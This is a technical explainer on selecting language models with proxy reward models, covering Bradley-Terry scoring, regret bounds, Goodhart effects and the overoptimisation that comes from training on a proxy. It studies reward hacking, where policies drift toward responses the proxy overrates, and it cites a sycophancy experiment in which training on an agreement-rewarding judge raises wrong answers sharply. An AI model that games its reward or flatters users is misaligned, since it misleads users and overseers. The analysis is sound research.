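# Choosing models with proxy reward models: how far the result depends on the proxy, and whether off-the-shelf reward models can replace human preference

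## What reward models are and what they are used to choose

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use the scores to choose which of several answers to show a user, which saved copy of a model to keep, which training method to adopt, and which finished model to deploy. In each case the reward model is a proxy, because its score stands in for the preference the developer cares about.

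Anyone who wants such a proxy can choose from many. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested more than a hundred. Two practical questions are how much the outcome of a choice depends on which reward model the developer used, and when a reward model that somebody else trained, on other people's comparisons, can replace the people whose preferences matter.

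### Training on pairs of responses

To gather training data for a reward model, a developer samples two responses to each prompt from a language model and asks people which is better. The reward model usually starts as a language model too. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design, in which a small linear layer on top of the network converts its final internal state into a single number.

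What connects these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the person's choice 2 points higher than the alternative, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

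The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every response's score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only in this way also have the same best policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) under the usual RLHF objective.

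The constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to one prompt, or between two models that answer the same set of prompts, but it distorts comparisons of scores across prompts. In an example from Lambert, a developer has four responses to each of five prompts and wants to keep five responses for further training. Taking the best response to each prompt gives one per prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall drops the fifth prompt, because its best response scores only 0.6. If 1 were added to all four of the fifth prompt's scores, which no human comparison could contradict, the first rule would keep the same responses, but the second would give the fifth prompt four of the five places.

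The formula also assumes that people's choices fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025, *Preference learning made easy*). Real people's choices need not follow this rule. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for a set of scores to reproduce the choices, which is that the log-odds of those choices sum to zero around every cycle of responses. When the condition fails, training still returns scores, and they can reverse the ranking that people would give on reflection. Even scores that fit the choices well may not measure quality, because a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers also fits the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model will learn it as though it were quality.

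### Four kinds of choice

A reward model can be used with a language model, called the policy, in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that its responses score higher on average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for this, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. To compute this divergence, divide the probability the policy gives a response by the probability the starting model gives it, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov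 and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model. A reward model can still be used beforehand to choose the preferred response in each pair.

Developers can use reward models to make choices that differ in what the candidates are and in whether the proxy was already used in training them.

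| Choice | Candidates | Trained on the proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| A response | N samples from one policy | Not if the policy never met this reward model |
| A checkpoint | Copies of the policy saved at different points of one run | Yes, if the run maximised this reward model's score; no, if it used other labels |
| A training recipe or its settings | Models from runs that differ in data, algorithm, learning rate or KL penalty | Often, and to different degrees |
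| A finished model | Complete models, often from different developers | Usually not, with exceptions |

The last column matters because training a policy on a proxy moves it towards responses the proxy overrates. The proxy's scores are then least reliable on the candidates it has to compare, and past some point higher scores can go with worse responses, which is called overoptimisation. A policy that wasn't trained on the proxy hasn't been shifted in this way, but picking the highest-scoring response from a very large number of samples also selects for the proxy's errors.

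Some finished models were trained with publicly released reward models, which is easy to overlook. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report for an open family of language models, states that preference training used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a released reward model that ranked near the top of the benchmarks at the time. Anyone who later used this reward model to compare Apertus with its rivals would be grading Apertus with the same signal that had trained it.

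Choosing between DPO checkpoints also requires a score other than the training loss. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent, and they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate. They also show that average reward, the figure most developers would take from a reward model, is a transformed win rate plus a constant, but only when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

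### Why people use released reward models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from a language model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Comparing 20 checkpoints with a baseline on 500 prompts takes 10,000 judgements, which would cost at least $10,000 from people and under $100 from a language model, and each new run repeats that cost. Lambert's example of a smaller vendor contract costs about $500,000 and delivers its data over six weeks, and buyers of labels for mathematics or code have to book weeks ahead. New teams often skip human data and use an off-the-shelf reward model, meaning a released one that they use as it is.

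Three kinds of reward model were available in 2026. Scalar models, the design described above, return only a number. One example is the Skywork model, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs curated jointly by people and AI systems. Generative reward models write a critique or a chain of reasoning before they give a score or a verdict. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), their training has moved from prompting, through supervised examples and DPO, to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. LLM judges are general language models prompted with grading instructions. A judge typically reads two responses and writes a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or "tie". This format gives no score for a single response, so choosing among many candidates requires comparing each with a common opponent or running a tournament.

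Sources disagree about which kind of reward model is best. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says generative models hold up better on unfamiliar data, whereas Lambert finds that they tend to trail on reward-model benchmarks. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on the subject. In most of their test, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best overall average, 84.1, against 79.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge, but on mathematics Gemini scored 89.8 and Skywork 77.6. The prompted judges in the test date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the overall order may well have changed.

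Human and synthetic preference data differ in their errors as well as their price. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. If that is right, the low price of synthetic data has limited value, because collecting more of it does not remove the bias. Ten times as many prompts will average out much of the noise in a set of human votes, but they will only give a more precise measurement of a reward model's systematic bias toward, say, long answers.

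### Three meanings of "sensitive"

True reward is the preference one wants to satisfy, expressed as a score. Selection regret is the true reward of the best candidate minus the true reward of the candidate chosen, so it is zero when the proxy picks the best candidate. Because regret is measured only against the other candidates on the list, a choice among five poor models can have zero regret.

People who call a selection "sensitive to the reward model" may mean that a different reward model picks a different winner, that true quality is lost (measured by regret), or that scores change on downstream benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, coding or tool use. A selection can be sensitive in one of these senses and not at all in another.

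Counting how often two reward models pick different responses doesn't measure how much true reward is lost by picking the worse one. For example, two responses to the same prompt, A and B, might have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.96. One reward model scores them 1.3 and 1.1 and picks A, while another scores them 0.8 and 0.9 and picks B. The regret of picking B is only 0.04, and by the Bradley-Terry formula people would prefer A to B 51% of the time. If B's true reward were −1.00 and both models' scores stayed the same, the count would not change, but the regret would be 2.00 and people would prefer A 88% of the time.

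Near-ties of the first sort are common enough that Malik and colleagues built part of their benchmark around them. A language model asked to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers, so a reward model that scores "red" above "green" does no harm. It is more worrying when reward models agree on a bad choice. If both had picked the bad B, the choice would have looked perfectly stable despite a regret of 2.00. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence of a good choice when they might share the same fault.

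Benchmark scores are a different kind of measure, mostly of whether an answer is correct or a task complete, and the size of any effect depends on which tests go into the average. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor to Apertus, preference training raised the larger model's average over the whole development suite by 5.9 points and its chat score by 25.9. Judged by the average alone, that stage of training would seem much less consequential than it would judged by chat.

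### Whose preference

In practice, the true reward, which the discussion so far has treated as known, is an average over people who disagree. If 60 out of 100 people prefer response A and 40 prefer B, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The gap would be the same if each of the 100 people chose A six times out of ten, so it doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. The ranking can also change with the people asked, since the same two responses would be ranked the other way if 60 out of a different 100 people preferred B.

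So even for a preference oracle, an imaginary source that always reports correctly which of two responses is preferred, someone would have to specify whose preference it reports. In Zhang and Ranganath's formal account, the developer specifies the prompts and the models to compare, but the preference labels come from whatever setting the developer collects them in. Zhao warns that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority, and that a reward model may predict held-out preferences accurately overall while systematically failing one group of raters. With a released reward model, its builders and the people who labelled its data have already decided whose preferences it predicts.

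Apertus's developers applied the Skywork reward model only to prompts they classed as non-controversial, reasoning that for most topics people broadly agree on what makes an answer correct, helpful and harmless. For the smaller model's value-laden safety prompts, *Apertus 1.5* instead describes a judge model that reads each response alongside a written charter and comments on how to bring the response closer to the charter. Readers can look up which values the developers chose, though the charter does not settle whose values are right.

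## Theory: how proxy error affects a choice among fixed candidates

Suppose a developer scores several candidates with a proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. Candidate k has true mean reward V_k and mean proxy score P_k = V_k + e_k, where the error e_k is the amount by which the proxy overrates the candidate. The candidates are fixed, so choosing among them does not change any e_k, whereas training a candidate on the proxy would change its error.

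### A bound on regret

Let c be the candidate with the highest proxy score and b the candidate with the highest true reward. Then

P_c ≥ P_b

V_c + e_c ≥ V_b + e_b

V_b − V_c ≤ e_c − e_b.

The left side of the last line is the selection regret, so the regret is at most the error of the chosen candidate minus the error of the best one. This bound holds whatever the source or size of the errors. If a reward model overrates the chosen model by 0.40 and the best model by 0.35, the regret is at most 0.05.

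Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms pick the winner of an online experiment, give an identity that shows how loose this bound is. Regret equals the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its own true value, minus the amount by which that score exceeds the true value of the best candidate:

regret = (P_c − V_c) − (P_c − V_b) = (e_c − e_b) − (P_c − P_b).

The bound therefore exceeds the regret by the winner's lead over b on the proxy, so a large lead is reassuring. If the winner leads every rival by 0.3, and the developer has good reason to think that no two candidates' errors differ by more than 0.2, the winner must be the best candidate.

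A bias that all candidates share adds the same amount to e_c and e_b, so it cancels. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes this point about leaderboards, where only a bias towards particular models can change the winner. For example, if a reward model gives extra credit for length, this does no harm, however large the credit, when the models write answers of about the same length. But if one model writes much longer answers than the rest, a developer who chooses it can lose at most the additional credit it receives over the others.

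Subtracting V from P only makes sense if both use the same scale, and a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the winner unchanged. The bound therefore holds for every such rescaling, and the developer can use the one that gives the smallest difference in errors.

### When quality and error are both normal

To estimate a typical regret, one has to assume something about how quality and error vary between candidates. The usual assumption is that both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. If true quality has standard deviation σ_V and error has standard deviation σ_e, the correlation between proxy and truth across candidates is

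r = σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_e²).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value of a candidate once its score is known. If its score is some distance above the average score, its expected true value is r² times that distance above the average true value. The highest of K scores lies on average m_K standard deviations above the mean, where m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. A standard deviation of the scores is σ_V / r, so the winner's expected true value is r² × m_K × σ_V / r, or

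r × m_K × σ_V.

An oracle that always picked the best candidate would gain m_K × σ_V over a random pick on average, and the proxy achieves a fraction r of that gain. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page with tables of m_K, gives 1.54 for ten candidates. A proxy with r = 0.8 would on average pick a winner 1.23 standard deviations better than the average candidate, for a regret of 0.31. More candidates can make up for a weaker proxy. With 23 candidates, m_K is 1.93 and 0.8 × 1.93 is 1.54, so this proxy does as well on average as an oracle choosing among 10.

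People usually report a reward model's pairwise accuracy rather than its correlation with the truth. In the normal model one determines the other. For two candidates drawn at random, the difference in true quality and the difference in proxy score also correlate at r, and the proxy orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

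with the arcsine in radians. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the same quantity as an integral and solve it numerically, but this closed form gives the same values.

| Correlation r | Pairwise accuracy | True value of the winner among 10 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 1.38 | 0.15 |
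| 1.0 | 100% | 1.54 | 0 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations of true quality, with the average candidate at zero. A proxy that misranks one pair in five still captures 80% of the available gain, because most of the pairs it misranks are close in quality.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides data for a rough check of the formula. Five LLM judges each chose among four responses to about 500 prompts, and the paper compared their choices with reference scores for the same responses. GPT-5.2's scores correlated with the reference at 0.70 within prompts, and its choices captured 69.4% of the oracle's gain over a random pick. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.23 and 18.6%. For all five judges, the share of the gain captured was within six percentage points of the formula's prediction.

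### Two proxies with the same accuracy

Two reward models that each have r = 0.8 and independent errors correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because their scores share only true quality. By the arcsine formula, they order 72% of pairs the same way. A developer with two candidates who swapped one reward model for the other would therefore get a different winner 28% of the time, but the winner's average quality would stay the same because both reward models are equally accurate.

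Shared errors make reward models agree more often. If their errors have correlation ρ, their scores have correlation r² + ρ(1 − r²). With ρ = 0.5 that is 0.82, and the two reward models agree with each other on 81% of pairs, although each matches the truth on only 79.5%. This could easily happen with two released reward models that had the same base model or similar preference data.

### A narrow field of candidates

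Because r depends on the spread of true quality as well as on the proxy's error, the same reward model can have a high correlation on one set of candidates and a low one on another. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. True quality might have a standard deviation of 1 across models from different developers but only 0.25 across checkpoints a few hundred steps apart, so r would be lower for the checkpoints.

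| | Wide field | Narrow field |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 1 | 0.25 |
| Correlation r | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 85% | 65% |
| Oracle's gain among 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| Proxy's gain among 10 | 1.38 | 0.17 |
| Regret | 0.16 | 0.21 |

So a proxy that ranks different models well may fail on neighbouring checkpoints. In the narrow field, choosing by the proxy achieves less than half of the available gain, but the loss is modest because the available gain is small. With this error and ten candidates, average regret peaks at about 0.23, when the spread of quality is close to 0.4, and falls towards zero as the candidates become identical.

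The measured correlation between a proxy and the reference scores depends on which candidates are compared. In Landesberg's data, when each prompt had four responses of similar quality, a GPT-5 judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over the whole dataset. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82 and the same judge's share of the oracle's gain from 21% to 67%. A validation set that contains obviously bad candidates will therefore make a proxy look better than it is at separating good ones.

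The prediction about checkpoints assumes that the error stays at 0.5 as the candidates become more alike, but it may shrink too. Neighbouring checkpoints often write nearly the same text, and a reward model will then overrate them by nearly the same amount. If the differences in error shrank fourfold along with the differences in quality, r would stay at 0.89. The theory can't predict whether the error will shrink, so a developer needs measurements on the checkpoints themselves.

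### Noise shrinks with more prompts and bias does not

The scores above are averages over every prompt the developer cares about. In practice the developer scores a sample of n prompts, which adds random noise to each candidate's mean. If scores have variance s² across prompts, the noise has variance s²/n, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves its standard deviation. The bias e_k is the error that would remain with unlimited prompts.

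In the following example, model B is truly better than model A by 0.03, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. One reward model is unbiased, and the other overrates A by 0.05 relative to B.

| Prompts | B wins, unbiased reward model | B wins, biased reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 2% |

With the biased reward model, collecting more prompts makes the wrong choice almost certain. A confidence interval computed from the 10,000 scores would be narrow and would not reveal the bias, because it measures only the noise.

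Averaging also explains why the same judge can be poor at choosing between responses and good at comparing models. When a developer picks one response to one prompt, the judge's full error on each response affects the choice. Over thousands of prompts, most of these errors cancel unless they systematically favour one model. Landesberg therefore recommends separate checks for the two uses.

Scoring all candidates on the same prompts removes another source of noise. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the GPT-5 judge's scores lay between prompts, because some prompts produced high or low scores for every response. This variance cancels when two models answer the same prompts, so comparing them with the same precision takes only about a quarter as many prompts as when they answer different ones. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent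 and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, found a similar advantage in data from 448 selections among language models and classifiers. For the same total number of items scored, the winner's score was markedly less inflated when candidates shared items than when each had its own.

### Mean score and win rate can disagree

Even with one reward model and no noise, the winner can depend on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose two models answer three prompts.

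| Prompt | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 1.00 |

B has the higher mean, but A wins on two of the three prompts. Converting each score difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't remove the conflict, because the probabilities that people prefer A are 88%, 88% and 1%, which average 59%. B's lead of 5 on the third prompt outweighs A's two leads combined in the mean, but a win rate counts it as at most one loss for A.

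Whether A or B should win depends on what the developer wants. The mean is the better guide if the score differences reflect real differences in benefit and B avoided a serious failure on the third prompt. A developer who wants users to prefer the model's answers as often as possible should use the win rate.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders the responses, but a comparison of mean scores also depends on the sizes of the gaps between individual scores. In the example, a second reward model that scored B's third response 1 instead of 3 would order all three pairs as before and have the same pairwise accuracy. B's mean would fall to 0.33, though, and A would win by either measure.

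### Regressional Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. The most basic is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score selects for high error as well as high true value, because both contribute to the score.

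In the normal model, if r = 0.8 and true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.75 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. The winner among ten candidates then has an average score of 1.92, of which 1.23 is true quality and 0.69 is error, so the proxy overestimates the winner by 0.69 on average. Arbuzov's general formula for the overestimate, σ_e × √(1 − r²) × m_K in the notation used here, gives the same value. The overestimate occurs even though the proxy is right on average across all candidates.

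*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this inflation when the score was unbiased but noisy. In the experiments, Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

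*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, since Bayesian reasoning is enough. In the normal model, the correction multiplies every score's distance from the mean by r², here 0.64. This gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's quality, but it doesn't change the ranking, so it can't reduce regret. The correction can change the winner when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a model that scores 2.0 above average on a few prompts, with r² = 0.4, has an expected quality 0.8 above average. A model that scores 1.5 above average on many prompts, with r² = 0.8, has an expected quality 1.2 above average and is the better choice.

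Corrections that go further can be counterproductive if the only aim is to choose well. Berman and colleagues compared several ways of removing the winner's overestimate in simulated experiments. To minimise regret, they recommend choosing the option with the highest uncorrected average whenever the options really differ. Corrected estimates are useful for forecasting how the chosen option will perform.

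### Heavy-tailed error

Under the normal model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, and adding candidates always raises the winner's expected quality. Both results depend on very large errors being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general version for light-tailed errors, whose probability falls faster than exponentially as they get larger. The paper shows that if quality has no upper limit and is independent of the error, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

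*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when the error is normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal weakens only slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme values are much more common, the correlation can become negative.

A simple example shows how a larger field can then make the choice worse. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that each candidate has a 1% chance of receiving a huge bonus unrelated to its quality. Whenever any candidate receives a bonus, the one with the largest bonus wins, and on average it is no better than a random pick. With 10 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none receives a bonus, and the winner's average quality is 1.39. With 100 candidates, that chance falls to 37% and the average quality to 0.92. With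 1,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly receives a bonus, so the choice is practically random. This problem matters more for best-of-N sampling, where N can be in the hundreds, than for a choice among ten finished models.

Viakhirev and colleagues' results limit how much noise of known variance can inflate the winner's score. For ten equally good candidates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, normal noise inflates the winning score by 1.54 on average, and no other distribution can inflate it by more than 2.12. This limit is hard to use in practice because a small validation sample may miss the rare errors that make up most of the variance. In the example above, a check of 50 candidates has about a 60% chance of including no bonus, which would make the reward model look perfect.

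### Assumptions that real reward models break

Some judges give discrete scores. Landesberg asked the GPT-5 judge for a number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Given the judge's within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the formula predicts 27% of the oracle's gain, but the actual figure was 21%. Having the judge compare two responses directly recovered some of the lost information. Ties fell to 4% of pairs, and the share of the oracle's gain in choices between two responses rose from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison does not always help, though. In a smaller test with four candidates, two judges did worse when they compared every pair than when they scored each response separately.

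True quality need not be normal either. In one test on RewardBench 2, where most prompts have a single correct response among four, a proxy with a correlation of 0.63 achieved 87% of the oracle's gain. Hu and Tang's rewrites were occasionally disastrous, which gave the true effects a long lower tail. The normal formula then overstated the fraction of a winner's measured lead that was real, though its average error in that fraction was only 0.064. For small sets of candidates like theirs, which had four each, the formula is a serviceable approximation.

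The assumption that error is unrelated to quality and to the kind of candidate is harder to defend. A reward model that rewards length or confident wording makes similar mistakes on every response with that trait, so its errors are correlated and may be largest on the responses that score highest. Wen and colleagues compared the normal model's predictions with best-of-N results for reward models trained on differently corrupted labels, and some pairs fell far from the predicted curve. Among pairs with similar accuracy, some showed almost no fall in true reward as selection became stronger, while others showed a clear decline. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall while the proxy score was still rising, which could not happen if normal, independent error were the only problem.

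## Theory: how proxy error grows when a model is trained on the proxy

The bound on regret among fixed candidates depends on each candidate's error, and training on the proxy changes those errors. When two responses have equal true reward, training favours the one that the proxy overrates more, so the average error usually rises. The bound still holds for the trained models, but only with their errors after training, not those a developer measured beforehand.

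### The policy that training aims for

The usual RLHF objective is the average score minus a KL penalty. Let base(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y, and r(y) the proxy's score for it. If the penalty has weight 1/β, exactly one policy maximises the objective:

π_r(y) = base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty. If one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 4.

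*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof that π_r is the unique optimum. For any policy μ, the objective equals a constant minus KL(μ ‖ π_r)/β, and this divergence is zero only when μ is π_r. If the true reward is h(y) and policies are judged by average true reward minus the KL penalty, the best policy is π_h. By the same identity, the regret from training on r instead is KL(π_r ‖ π_h)/β. Unlike selection regret, this regret counts the penalty as well as the true reward. The formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real runs do not.

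### The coverage-and-variance bound

Suppose a developer checks the proxy against true labels on responses drawn from some distribution q, which could be the base model's own output. Dandapanthula and colleagues call q the query distribution, and they prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_q(h − r).

The proof blends the two rewards. Let r_t = r + t(h − r), so that t = 0 gives the proxy and t = 1 the true reward, and let π_t be the best policy for each blend. Differentiating log Z twice with respect to t gives β² times the variance of h − r under π_t, and integrating back gives an exact expression:

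regret = β × ∫ (1 − t) Var_π_t(h − r) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

The developer has no samples from most of these policies. But if no response is more than C times as likely under any π_t as under q, the variance under π_t is at most C times the variance under q. The integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which gives the bound.

The variance measures how unevenly the proxy errs on the checked responses. If the proxy overrates every response by the same amount, the variance is zero and the proxy causes no regret. The coverage factor, C, is 10 if the best policy for some blend makes a response ten times as common as it was in the check, and infinite if the check could never have produced that response.

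A two-response example, simplified from one in the paper, shows how the factors interact. The base model gives a good response 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0 and −1, but the proxy scores them 0 and +1. The check uses the base model's responses, so the variance of the error is 0.04 whatever β is.

| β | Bad responses after training | Coverage factor | Regret | Bound |
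|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 6.9 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 35.5 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.8 | 1.51 | 15.3 |

The bound is loose at high β, but it is right that it grows, because the proxy's errors are the same in every row while training makes the response it gets wrong more and more common. If the check had drawn the two responses equally often, C at β = 4 would be 2 instead of 35.5, but the bound for this proxy would be no lower because the variance would rise to 1. A repaired proxy with a variance of 0.04 on the balanced check would have a regret of at most 0.16. The same variance measured on base responses would not guarantee this.

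Dandapanthula and colleagues found a similar jump with a real language model. Qwen3.8-27B answered 3.1% of trivia questions incorrectly after a user had voiced a wrong belief. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. Each question had only two permitted answers, so they could compute the optimum for β = 4 exactly, and it was wrong 37.7% of the time.

When β is very small, training barely changes the policy, so the coverage factor hardly matters. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that the divergence between the ideal policy and the proxy's policy is then about β²/2 times the variance of the proxy's error over the base model's responses. Dividing by β gives the bound above with C = 1. Light training is therefore the only case where checking the proxy on the base model's responses is nearly enough.

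The builders of a released reward model first checked it on the data they trained it with. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a parallel bound for this situation, in which a coefficient based on chi-squared divergence amplifies the reward model's error on its training data. The coefficient grows as the policy produces more responses that were rare in those data. If a team's language model writes quite differently from the models that supplied the original comparisons, the coefficient may be large even before training.

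### How the loss grows as the penalty is relaxed

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, leave the penalty out of the comparison and ask how much true reward the proxy costs. They call the difference between proxy and true reward, N(y) = r(y) − h(y), the preference residual. The loss has an exact formula:

loss = Cov( h, w_h × (1 − exp(βN) / E_h[exp(βN)]) ).

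Here w_h(y) is π_h(y)/base(y), E_h is an average over the ideal policy's responses, and the covariance is over the base model's responses. The important term is exp(βN), the factor by which the proxy's error multiplies a response's weight. If the proxy overrates a response by 0.5, this factor is 1.6 at β = 1, 7 at β = 4 and 148 at β = 10.

The paper also bounds how much the trained policy's true reward can change when one bounded reward model is swapped for another. The change is at most the product of a constant, the standard deviation of true reward, and the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores on the base model's responses. In the worst case the constant is β × exp(2βm), where β rises as the penalty is relaxed and m is the largest score either model gives. So two reward models that nearly agree on the base model's responses must produce policies with similar true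 reward when β is small, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as β grows.

The exponential is an upper bound on the harm and a poor guide to its usual size. In the two-response case at β = 4, the constant is about 12,000 and the bound on lost true reward is 237, while the actual loss is 0.36. The actual loss in that case goes from 0.02 at β = 1 to 0.97 at β = 8 and can never exceed 1. The loss can also be negative. If a proxy doubles every true reward, training on it has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy ends up with more true reward than the "ideal" policy because it has moved further from the base model.

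Whether a KL penalty protects against unbounded proxy errors depends on the tails of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that with light-tailed error, relaxing the penalty lets optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true reward. With heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores with no more true reward than the base model. The penalty does little to prevent this, because moving a little probability onto responses with enormous errors barely increases the KL divergence. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light tails, so moderate errors on rare responses are probably a greater concern for them.

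### Two proxies and five responses

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate in full, in which two proxies score a model's five possible responses.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
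| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare responses, d and e. Proxy B is almost perfect, except that it gives its highest score to response a, which is both the worst and the most common. The base model's average true reward is 0.31.

Under best-of-N, the chance of returning a response is F^N − G^N, where F is the base probability of drawing that response or a lower-scoring one, and G is the probability of drawing a lower-scoring one. That gives these averages:

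| N | True reward, proxy A | Score on A | True reward, proxy B | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With proxy A, true reward peaks at N = 8, when the winner is most often c. Larger samples are more likely to contain d or e, and eventually e nearly always wins. With proxy B, a wins whenever it appears, so every increase in N lowers true reward. The KL-regularised optimum behaves similarly. Under proxy A, its true reward peaks near 0.67 and drops to 0.40 by β = 20. Under proxy B, it falls from the start.

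Pairwise accuracy would have been a poor predictor of these results. Proxy A correctly orders 94% of pairs of different responses drawn from the base model, while proxy B correctly orders 21%. Proxy A's accuracy predicts its performance fairly well at N = 8 but very poorly at N = 1,000. On a benchmark that gave all ten possible pairs equal weight, A would score 50% and B 60%, so B would rank higher even though it never helps.

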